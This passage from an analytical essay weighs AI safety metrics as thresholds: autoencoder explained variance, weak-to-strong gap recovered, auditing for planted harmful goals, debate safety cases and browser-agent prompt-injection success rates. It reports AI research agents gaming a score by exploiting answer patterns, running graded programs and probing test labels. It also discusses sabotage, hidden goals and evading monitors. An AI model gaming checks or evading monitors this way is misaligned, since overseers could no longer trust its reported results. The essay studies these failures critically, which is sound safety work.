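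This is a serious problem for a threshold, because the same score of 71% went with very different levels of success, and the autoencoders were worst at finding features like the one-in-a-million behaviour. Real activations may be structured differently from the artificial ones, but nobody can run the same check on a real model because nobody knows its true features.

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues used a different comparison. They trained autoencoders in which they had fixed some of the parts at random values, or kept them close to random values, and compared these with normal ones:

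| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated rating of how interpretable the components are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising concepts from a few components | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If a partly random autoencoder nearly matches a normal one on all four tests, passing those tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. The results don't show that normal autoencoders learn nothing, because the partly random versions could still learn. In one of them, each component's direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point.

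Medical imaging shows more clearly that good reconstruction does not guarantee useful components. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), autoencoders for an image model with random weights explained 59–92% of the variance, a range similar to that for trained models. But using these autoencoders' components to identify anatomy gave a score of only 0.61–0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The trained models' own activations scored about 0.91, and the best sparse versions kept at least 90% of that.

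SAEBench was meant to offer more useful measures than reconstruction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of its tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, these two gave an autoencoder a lower score the longer it trained. One was also so noisy that two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a reliable comparison, though the average score was only 0.094. The most reliable test, which uses 113 datasets, could distinguish very different autoencoders but was less reliable for similar ones.

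Plain reconstruction error was steadier than any test in the audit. This may partly explain why researchers keep reporting it, but a steady metric can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that one type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise, without learning the true features. A developer under pressure to reach a required explained variance could choose such an autoencoder and meet the requirement without understanding the model any better.

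### A guarantee about the average

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, come closer to a formal criterion. They replace a layer's activations with the reconstruction, test the result on new text, and derive an upper limit on the original model's loss. Simplified, the limit is:

average loss of the model ≤ average loss with the reconstruction + average gap between the two + allowance for unfamiliar components + margin for sampling error

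Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the guarantee as informative if the limit is lower than the loss of a program that assigns every next word the same probability. Three models met this criterion, including Llama-3-8B, whose later layers were easier to certify than its earlier ones.

This criterion has a definite meaning, but beating random guesses is a very low standard for safety. The guarantee also covers only average loss. Suppose the loss on any text can vary by at most 20 bits per word and the test uses 100,000 texts. The margin for sampling error at 95% confidence is then about 0.28 bits. A failure on one text in a million can change the average by at most 0.00002 bits, about 14,000 times less than the margin. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal don't claim to detect such failures, and they treat the question of whether people can understand the components as out of scope.

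### Converting the score into training compute

The amount of compute needed to train an equally good model is a measure with a clearer meaning. Researchers insert the reconstruction into the model, measure the loss, and use the known relationship between training compute and loss to find how much compute would give that loss. The reconstruction in the earlier table raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.3. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.3, the model with the reconstruction inserted is as good as one trained with 10% of the original compute. The same reconstruction had a loss recovered of 97% against a zeroed layer.

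In 2024, OpenAI researchers inserted the reconstruction from a 16-million-component autoencoder into GPT-4, which then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 is now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current tools, but converting a rise in loss into lost training compute is still useful. It also reflects how much more a given rise in loss damages a better model. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is equivalent to losing far more compute than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

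A developer can use the compute measure to derive a minimum threshold. Suppose that models trained with 30% of the full model's compute can't hack into well-defended networks, but the full model can. A reconstruction equivalent to 10% could easily lack whatever makes the hacking possible, so the developer shouldn't rely on it to monitor that ability and should require a score above 30%. Even that may not be enough, because a reconstruction equivalent to 50% could preserve most abilities and still lack that one.

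Conmy raised two objections to judging autoencoders by their effect on overall performance. If researchers want to explain one narrow task, performance on other text doesn't matter. And if dangerous abilities appear suddenly between one generation of models and the next, an autoencoder might capture them despite a large rise in loss. Both are reasons to measure the dangerous ability directly. A developer worried about hacking could insert the autoencoder's reconstruction and test whether the model can still hack. A clear drop in hacking ability would show that the autoencoder had missed something important, but continued hacking ability wouldn't show that anyone understood how the model hacks.

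### Counting the parts that researchers understand

Campos and colleagues at SaferAI suggest another measure, the share of a model's components that researchers have reverse-engineered, as a possible key control indicator. This is closer to measuring understanding than reconstruction is, but it is underspecified. A component could be a single artificial neuron, a larger unit of the network or an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary. "Reverse-engineered" could mean that someone has given the component a plausible label or can predict exactly what it will do. A simple share also weights all components equally, whether they handle commas or deception.

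Researchers also don't know how much of a harmful behaviour they would have to understand to notice it. Suppose the behaviour depends on ten components, and researchers understand all components except a random 5%. They would have about a 60% chance of understanding all ten, but an almost 100% chance of understanding at least one. So whether 95% is enough depends on how many of the ten they must understand to become suspicious. The missing components are also unlikely to be a random sample. If they are mainly the rare ones, as in the experiment with artificial activations, both chances could be much lower.

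### Counting what auditors find

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move to "pragmatic interpretability". *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical commentary by Yogesh, describes the approach as judging a tool by whether it improves a chosen practical result. For safety, a natural result to choose is the share of hidden problems that auditors find. To measure this, researchers train a harmful goal into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know the goal, and count how often they identify it.

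Anthropic (2026) used a test of this kind for the natural language autoencoder, a tool it introduced in May. One language model describes an activation in ordinary words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. The tool explains 60–80% of the variance, according to AI Beat (2026), which is less than many sparse autoencoders explain. Noqta reports that AI agents using the tool identified a hidden harmful motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the baselines.

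Explained variance may still be a fair guide to progress within one method, even if it is a poor guide for comparing methods. Anthropic found that the descriptions became more informative as training for reconstruction continued.

Unlike explained variance, a detection rate fits directly into a risk model. If the developer fixes or withholds every model in which auditors find a harmful goal, then:

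remaining risk = chance of a harmful goal × (1 − detection rate) × chance of disaster if released

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of having a hidden harmful goal, and such a goal would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster within a year. Without an audit, the risk of a disaster that year is 1 in 1,000, but the developer tolerates at most 1 in 10,000. These figures, like the remaining risks in the table, are invented.

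| Detection rate | Remaining risk per year | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 in 1,030 | No |
| 15% | 1 in 1,180 | No |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | No |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |

The sufficiency threshold is one minus the ratio of the tolerated risk to the risk without an audit. Here, the threshold is 90%. Raising the detection rate from 3% to 15% removes only about an eighth of the remaining risk, though it is impressive as research. Repeating the audit would help only if the audits failed independently. At a detection rate of 15%, reaching 90% would take 15 independent audits, and auditors who use the same tool will often miss the same goals.

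The detection rate needs a confidence bound too. If auditors find 9 of 10 planted goals, the true rate could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. To show a rate of at least 90%, they would have to find 29 out of 29 different planted goals. They also need a limit on false alarms, because auditors who accuse every model would catch every planted goal. If 1% of models have a harmful goal and auditors wrongly accuse 5% of the others, most of their accusations will be false.

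The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a model has a harmful goal. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, the developer in the example meets its tolerance without any audit. If it is 10%, the detection rate has to be 99%. Goals that arise by accident may also be harder to find than planted ones, particularly if a capable model tries to hide them. But researchers can make planted goals harder to find. For example, they can directly test for the failure that an average score hides by training a model to misbehave on only one input in a million and seeing whether auditors notice.

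The same experiments could show whether explained variance has a sufficiency threshold. Researchers could build versions of a tool with scores of 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and give them to auditors looking for the same planted goals. If the detection rate rose reliably with explained variance and passed 90% at a score of, say, 95%, that score would be the threshold for that tool and that kind of goal. But a threshold found for one type of tool probably wouldn't hold for another, since autoencoders with the same score on the artificial activations found anything from 7% to 43% of the true features.

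## What gap recovered would have to reach

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is easier to relate to harm than explained variance, because the three scores behind it also give an error rate. If the scores are accuracies, then:

student's error rate = ceiling's error rate + (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − weak)

The table applies this to two invented tasks.

| PGR | Errors with a weak supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 90% | Errors with a weak supervisor at 90% and a ceiling at 99.99% |
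|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16% | 2.0% |
| 0.97 | 10.9% | 0.31% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% |

On the easier task (the right-hand column), a student with a PGR of 0.97 still makes about 31 times as many errors as the ceiling model. A developer who chose the strong model for its 99.99% accuracy would lose most of that advantage. To make at most twice as many errors as the ceiling model, the student would need a PGR of 0.999.

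Even a PGR of 1 may not be enough. A student that reaches a ceiling of 90% accuracy still has an error rate of 10%, which may be too high for the intended use. The ceiling model may also be unsafe in ways the task doesn't test, such as rare misbehaviour.

### What a PGR of 0.8 meant in 2023

Burns and colleagues first posted their weak-to-strong study in December 2023. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. Their results varied widely by task:

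| Task | PGR from simply training on the weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Supervising a chain of gradually larger models |
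| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on conversations without ratings |

In the best-known result, from the language questions, rewarding confidence raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student.

Results were worst on the task closest to real safety training. Companies train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then use it to train the assistant, so the assistant can learn the reward model's mistakes.

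Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including people's mistakes, so they may imitate human supervisors more closely than the student models imitated weak ones. The test tasks had also probably appeared in some form in the models' training data, whereas superhuman abilities may not appear in training data. Burns and colleagues wanted "extremely high reliability" in the alignment of superhuman models, and a PGR of 0.8 is not evidence of that.

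A PGR of 0.8 may not show that the supervision worked. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict which of a weak model's labels are correct, then trained the student only on the most trusted ones. On multiple-choice questions about world knowledge, one weak model scored 43.1% and the ceiling was 81.2%. The student scored 73.8% before any of this training, which is a PGR of 0.81 by the usual formula.

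Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring recovery from the untrained student's score instead of the weak model's. Training on randomly chosen weak labels recovered only 12% of the possible improvement by their formula, although the usual PGR would be 0.83. But their formula doesn't show the error rate either. One student recovered 101% on world-knowledge questions and got 12.9% of them wrong, while another recovered 91% on competition mathematics and got 73.4% of the problems wrong.

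Converting PGR into error rates also requires accuracies, but EleutherAI calculated PGR from a different score, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It left out four datasets on which the weak model, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999, because PGR means little when there is hardly any gap to recover. A low PGR isn't always dangerous either. For example, if the weak model's accuracy is 99.90% and the ceiling's is 99.95%, a student at 99.89% has a PGR of −0.2 but is wrong only about once in 900 answers.

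### What a PGR of 0.97 meant in 2026

In April 2026, AI agents came close to the maximum PGR on one task. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. It was again to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, with two small open models as supervisor and student. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The Claude agents then worked for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings in a forum. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

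The researchers then tried the agents' methods on mathematics and coding. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. If a developer had required a PGR of 0.95, the best method would have passed on chat, narrowly failed on mathematics and clearly failed on coding.

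A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic describes the method it used as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The trial therefore doesn't seem to have tested the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew, since they asked it only for a one-word choice between two replies.

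The agents also tried to game the score:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer.
- On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off which ones worked.
- Agents changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct answers.
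- One agent trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. Limiting the number of submissions didn't stop the tricks unless the limit was extremely strict. Some of the entries would also have passed an ordinary check on new data. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder test questions, because the same patterns appeared there.

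This is a serious problem for a threshold, because PGR is high whenever the student gets a good result, however it achieved it. A student that always chooses the most common answer has learned nothing from its supervisor and will fail wherever the most common answer is wrong. The 0.97 is probably also a little too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and were in effect tuning their methods on the test data.

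The experiment is strong evidence that AI agents can quickly improve a score they can measure, but much weaker evidence about how well weak supervision would work on anything else. The 0.97 is the gap recovered, not an accuracy. People often disagree about which of two replies is better, so even the ceiling model probably makes many mistakes.

### Safety headroom closed

A later study replaced the ceiling model with a perfect score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, obeying prompt injections and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. For each benchmark they calculated:

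headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and the optimum is always 1, the highest possible score. If a model starts at 40% and training closes 85% of the headroom, the new score is 91%. The agents' overall result was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The overall result can still be high when one benchmark improves much less than the others. For example, closing 99%, 99% and 62% of the headroom on three benchmarks gives an overall result of 85%.

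The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, depending on the behaviour. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents averaged 85%, compared with 20% for the methods that six human researchers proposed. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

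They checked the methods more thoroughly than in the April experiment. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI invents scenarios to provoke it. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those 39 became a reported result.

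A developer could meet a threshold on a single benchmark without making the model much safer in general. In the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, one team of agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to optimize against. Its best method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2% on one the team hadn't seen and −12% on another.

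A high result on several benchmarks may correspond to only a modest improvement in an audit. Petri rates the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful. For prompt injection, the best method lowered the average rating from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the best method closed over 80% of the benchmark headroom but lowered the rating only from 7.5 to 5.7. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did just as well in the audit. One near the bottom slightly improved the benchmark scores, but its audit rating was 8.1, worse than the untrained model's.

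The optimum of 1 is the top of the scale, not a risk tolerance. A much lower score could be acceptable for some products, such as the agent that only summarises public web pages, while even a perfect score wouldn't be enough for others. The benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average, and by the rule of three, a model that passes all 200 could still fail 1.5% of the time.

A model can also approach the optimum by becoming useless. When agents trained against a single jailbreak benchmark, the methods that failed a check for refusing harmless requests closed 95% of the gap to the optimum, while those that passed closed 43%.

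Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the headroom in Petri audits, while the released version had closed 72%. Anthropic was evidently willing to release a model below 100%, but without an estimate of the harm caused by the remaining 28%, we can't tell whether 72% was enough or whether 65% would also have been acceptable.

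### How many supervision errors are tolerable?

To derive a threshold for PGR, a developer would first have to find the highest error rate it can tolerate in the intended use. Suppose a company uses weak supervision to train a monitor, which approves or blocks the actions of its AI agents. The monitor reviews a million actions a year, and each error has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious incident. The company tolerates an average of one incident every ten years. (All these figures are invented.) The maximum error rate is then:

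0.1 incidents / (1,000,000 actions × 1/10,000) = 0.1%

Rearranging the conversion from the start of this section gives the sufficiency threshold:

minimum PGR = 1 − (maximum error rate − ceiling's error rate) / (ceiling − weak)

With a weak supervisor at 90% and a ceiling at 99.99%, the monitor needs a performance gap recovered (PGR) of at least 0.991. A PGR of 0.97 would lead to about three incidents every ten years. If the ceiling were only 99%, even a PGR of 1 would lead to one incident a year, so the company would need a better model or fewer risky actions.

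This calculation treats all errors alike, but blocking a harmless action may only delay work by a few minutes, while approving a dangerous one may cost millions of dollars. The company should estimate the two error rates separately, because it can't work them out from a single PGR.

The risk at a given PGR also depends on whether the errors cluster in high-stakes actions. Suppose 1,000 of the million actions are high-stakes and the monitor has the 0.31% error rate that corresponds to a PGR of 0.97. It makes 3,100 errors a year. If they are spread evenly, about three involve high-stakes actions. But a monitor with the same PGR could misjudge all 1,000 high-stakes actions and make only 2,100 errors elsewhere.

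We have good reason to expect the errors to cluster somewhat. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students had learned some of the supervisors' mistakes. If human supervisors are worst at judging complicated actions, and those are also the most dangerous, a student could learn to misjudge the most dangerous actions.

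*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that do safety research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, because they share weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues worry that researchers could combine many results with a common flaw and become confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents mean no harm.

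Chen and colleagues answer part of this by using benchmarks rather than human judgement to test whether a method works. But someone still has to judge how well the benchmarks represent real use, which is one of the judgements Bowkis and colleagues think people get systematically wrong.

A PGR measured under one set of conditions may also not hold under another. In the image-recognition experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, so the PGR was negative. A company that tested its monitor on ordinary actions could see a similar drop in PGR when its agents start a new kind of work.

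The company could avoid most of these problems by having experts carefully check a sample of the monitor's decisions, with extra cases from the high-stakes group. But calculating PGR requires correct answers, and once the company has those, it can measure the error rate directly and doesn't need PGR to decide whether to deploy. PGR is therefore useful mainly for comparing training methods on tasks where the answers are known. EleutherAI similarly concluded that even if a model generalises as intended, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

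### Limiting the damage from errors

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute outline how a developer might argue that a system is safe when people can't check most of its answers. They imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman system for AI research. The company trains the system through debate, hoping to make honesty the best strategy. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge that simulates human judgement rewards the more convincing one.

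The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as faked results. The safety case depends on the following quantities:

- ε, the highest share of the system's actions that are wrong
- n, the number of actions in one run
- Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome.

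Nobody knows which errors the training has missed, so Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does as much damage as possible. The developer then calculates how likely the system is to take Z bad actions in one run. The table shows this probability for invented values, assuming 1,000 actions per run and independent errors.

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance per run if 1% of actions are wrong | Chance per run if 0.1% are wrong |
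|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost certain | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 54% | About 1 in 9 million |

The tolerable error rate depends heavily on Z. An error rate of 0.1% would be far too high if one mistake were enough to cause a disaster, but could be acceptable if it took ten.

Assuming that bad actions are independent is again risky. At an error rate of 0.1%, a system would take about 100 bad actions over 100 runs. If it were trying to cause harm, it could take all of them in a single run. Buhl and colleagues try to prevent this by continuing to train the system during use, with debates about every action and frequent updates. If this kept the error rate at 0.1% within each run, the system could take only one bad action per run. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the system from continuing a plan in the next run.

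Random mistakes by the human judges matter less than systematic ones, because Buhl and colleagues expect the random ones to cancel out during training. How small the systematic mistakes have to be is still an open question. The developer would also need evidence that the system isn't holding back during training, which nobody yet knows how to provide reliably. The sketch explains what a tolerable error rate would depend on, but it doesn't establish that any current system meets one.

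Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument fails when the stakes are high. If one bad action is enough to cause a disaster, training the system after its first mistake comes too late. To keep the chance of disaster below 1 in 10,000 per run of 1,000 actions, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 10 million. The ceiling model with 99.99% accuracy is wrong a thousand times as often, so even a PGR of 1 would be far from enough. The developer could instead restrict what the system can do so that a disaster would take several mistakes.

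## Why a trend without a target value gives no date

A trend fitted to an improving safety metric can be used to predict the metric's value on a given date, but it does not determine which value is safe enough. Suppose that 1% of attempted attacks on an agent succeed today and that the rate halves every 4 months (both figures are illustrative). The trend predicts a rate of 0.125% in a year. To predict when the agent will be safe enough, a forecaster must first have a target rate and then find the date when the trend reaches it.

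| Success rate per attempt that counts as low enough | Months until the trend reaches it |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 13 |
| 0.01% | 27 |
| 0.001% | 40 |

All four dates come from the same data and the same fit. Two forecasters could agree about every measurement and still give dates three years apart, because one thinks 0.5% is enough and the other wants 0.001%. Running more tests wouldn't settle this, since the forecasters disagree about how much harm the attacks would do and how much is tolerable. Until someone sets a threshold for what is sufficient, the trend can't single out one date.

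Aiming for zero doesn't produce a date. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported an attack success rate of 11.2% for a new browser agent and set the goal of getting such figures "much closer to zero" before a wider release. Both 1% and 0.001% would meet that goal. Simon Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. That standard sets a definite target of zero, but a rate that keeps halving never reaches zero, so the trend gives no date for meeting it.

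Metrics of danger also lack target values. Anthropic had teams of experts work on biology problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, we cannot use the rise from 8.4 to 15 days to estimate when models will become dangerous.

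Anthropic has named such a value for at least one other metric. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's conclusions about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 would no longer hold for a model that scored above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete suspicious tasks without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.6 scored 18%. If the score doubled every year (an invented rate), a model would reach 60% after about 21 months. The 60% figure may be too high or too low, but critics can dispute it because Anthropic has stated it.

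### When the target moves

For prompt injection, a product that meets more attacks needs a lower attack success rate to stay within the same tolerance. If the number of attacks doubles every 6 months, the tolerated rate therefore halves every 6 months. The developer is chasing a target that moves away from it, and the trend reaches the target when:

m0 × 2^(−t/h) = m* × 2^(−t/g)

Here m0 is today's rate, m* is the rate that would be low enough today, h is the halving time of the rate and g is the doubling time of exposure. Solving for the time t gives:

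t = log2(m0/m*) / (1/h − 1/g)

In the example, the starting rate m0 is 1% and the halving time h is 4 months. If 0.1% would be low enough today and exposure doubles every 6 months, the rate reaches the target after t = 3.32 / (1/4 − 1/6), or about 40 months, instead of the 13 months it would take with constant exposure. By then, both the rate and the target have fallen to about 0.001%.

| Doubling time of exposure | Months until the target, if 0.1% is enough today | If 0.01% is enough today |
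|---|---|---|
| Exposure stays constant | 13 | 27 |
| 12 months | 20 | 40 |
| 6 months | 40 | 80 |
| 5 months | 66 | 133 |
| 4 months | Never | Never |

The date is most sensitive to exposure growth when exposure grows almost as fast as the safeguards improve. Shortening the doubling time of exposure from 6 months to 5 moves the date back by more than two years. At 4 months, the rate stays permanently at ten times the target. If exposure grows even faster, the product moves further from its target every month, even though the published test results keep improving.

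Exposure to attacks on Anthropic's browser agent has probably grown a great deal. The pilot in August 2025 had 1,000 users, and that November Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on its Max plan. When Anthropic published *Claude in Chrome is generally available* in 2026, the agent was available on every paid plan and could act without asking for approval each time.

The possible harm per successful attack may have grown too. The pilot version blocked financial websites, but according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the current version can open them with the user's permission. A cautious forecaster would therefore let g be the doubling time of the harm that would occur if every attack succeeded, not just the doubling time of the number of attacks.

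All this assumes the tolerance is a fixed total. A company could instead tolerate one emptied bank account a year for every million users. The threshold would then stay the same as the number of users grew, though more attacks per user would still lower it. A per-user tolerance seems reasonable for losses the company can refund. It makes little sense for disasters that kill people who never used the product, because having more users doesn't make those deaths more acceptable.

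The formula also assumes that the rate can keep halving, but a bounded metric may level off before it reaches its target. Suppose a rate starts at 1% and its distance from 0.2% halves every 4 months. After 4 months it is 0.6%, which is easy to mistake for the 0.5% that the original trend predicts. After a year it is 0.3%, and it will never reach 0.1%. False alarms from the grader could produce such a floor in the measurements even if the agent became perfect. The floor could also be real. The Decoder notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

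### Anthropic's browser figures

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since the pilot, so we can check whether real figures form a usable trend. The table combines the two announcements with Anthropic's figures from November 2025 and the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

| Published | Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
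| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 test cases from 29 attack scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% (first set of safeguards) |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% (improved safeguards) |
| 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional red teamers | 17.6% | 16.7% (strongest safeguards of November 2025) |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Professional attacks in 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 0% (auto mode) |
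| September 2026 | Opus 5 | Professional attacks in 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.09% | 0% (auto mode) |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | The same 110 environments | 2.64% | 0% (auto mode) |

The units also differ. The first row is a share of test cases, while the last three are measured per attempt. The two rows for Opus 4.5 count only attacks that the model encountered.

In November 2025, a forecaster might have noticed that the rate with safeguards had fallen from 11.2% to 1.4% in three months, an average of one halving a month. Extending that trend gives 0.1% by March 2026 and 0.01% by the end of June. But when Anthropic later tested Opus 4.5 against stronger attacks, with the best safeguards of November 2025, the rate was 16.7%, higher than the 11.2% in August.

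Neither conclusion is sound, because the attacks changed between the tests. The model with the 16.7% rate also used extended thinking, while the one with the 1.4% rate did not. In the July tests, extended thinking raised the rate for another model, Claude Opus 4.8, from 17.8% to 31.5%. Anthropic also replaced the grader with a more capable one and added manual review, but these changes reduced false alarms, so they probably don't explain the higher rate.

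We cannot link the old and new tests the way statisticians link price indices when the basket of goods changes, because a safeguard does not necessarily reduce the attack success rate by the same proportion on both. For Opus 4.5, the improved safeguards reduced the rate from 8.0% to 1.4% on the November test, but the strongest safeguards of that month reduced it only from 17.6% to 16.7% against professional attacks. Most of the protection apparently worked against the kinds of attack in the original test and did little against better ones.

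The choice of attacks can change the measured success rate this much even on a single day. In August 2025, the pilot's new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0% on a special set of four browser-specific attack types, but the rate on the broader set of 123 cases was still 11.2%.

A rate can also change when the model doesn't. Opus 5's rate fell from 3.70% in July to 2.09% in a September test that used a smaller set of environments. The chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% on a Gray Swan benchmark that covers other kinds of agent, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

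The largest change was in coding. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded across 40 scenarios. In September the figure was 2.68%, partly because the test now included requests that a safety classifier had passed to an older model. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test harsher than the threats it expects in practice, but will now use it as its main coding benchmark. A chart that joined the old figures to the new ones would show a sharp drop in safety at the point where the testing improved.

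Changing the tests is still the right thing to do. Attacks no longer succeed against Opus 5 on the pilot's evaluation, even without safeguards, so that test can't measure further progress and Anthropic has retired it. Zeros on the newer tests are also hard to use in a trend, because no successes in 110 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% per scenario.

The trend also depends on which models are plotted. In the September browser test, the newest model, Fable 5.1, had a higher rate without safeguards than Opus 5, and the older Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 0.28%. A line through the newest models would rise, while a line through the best result so far would be flat.

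The progress looks real. With safeguards, the success rate of professional attacks on the agent fell from 16.7% with Opus 4.5 to zero with Opus 5. With the same safeguards, the rate for Fable 5 was 0.3%, and Anthropic checked those successes by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. But a large improvement between two systems isn't enough to establish a reliable halving time or a target.

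Anthropic's decisions aren't enough to infer the target. It ran the pilot at 11.2%, expanded access at 1.4% and made the agent generally available when attacks on most current models had stopped succeeding. Each decision shows that Anthropic accepted that rate for those users under the restrictions then in force, but not the highest rate it would have accepted. Anthropic also gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and still strongly advises users not to manage financial accounts or medical information with the agent. For those uses, 0.08% on that test is evidently not low enough, but Anthropic doesn't name a rate that would be.

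### Three forecasts and their targets

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a plan to solve the core technical problems of aligning superhuman AI within four years. Its criterion for success was evidence and arguments that would convince machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. This may have been better than setting a target number too early, since nobody knew how to measure the problem, but nobody can identify the point on a trend curve at which experts will be convinced.

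The project's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The four years end in July 2027. The team studied weak-to-strong training, which is measured by performance gap recovered (PGR). In 2026, AI agents raised PGR on one chat task from 0.23 to 0.97 in five days. OpenAI never said what PGR would count as success, so we can't tell how much of the original goal this achieves. The rise was also so fast that a trend fitted to earlier results would have given the wrong date for almost any target between those two values.

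Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to naming a value in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). The essay set the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". "Most" presumably means more than half, so this is a rough target for a detection rate. The essay doesn't specify which problems count, how serious they are or how many false alarms are acceptable. "By 2027" could also mean the beginning or the end of that year.

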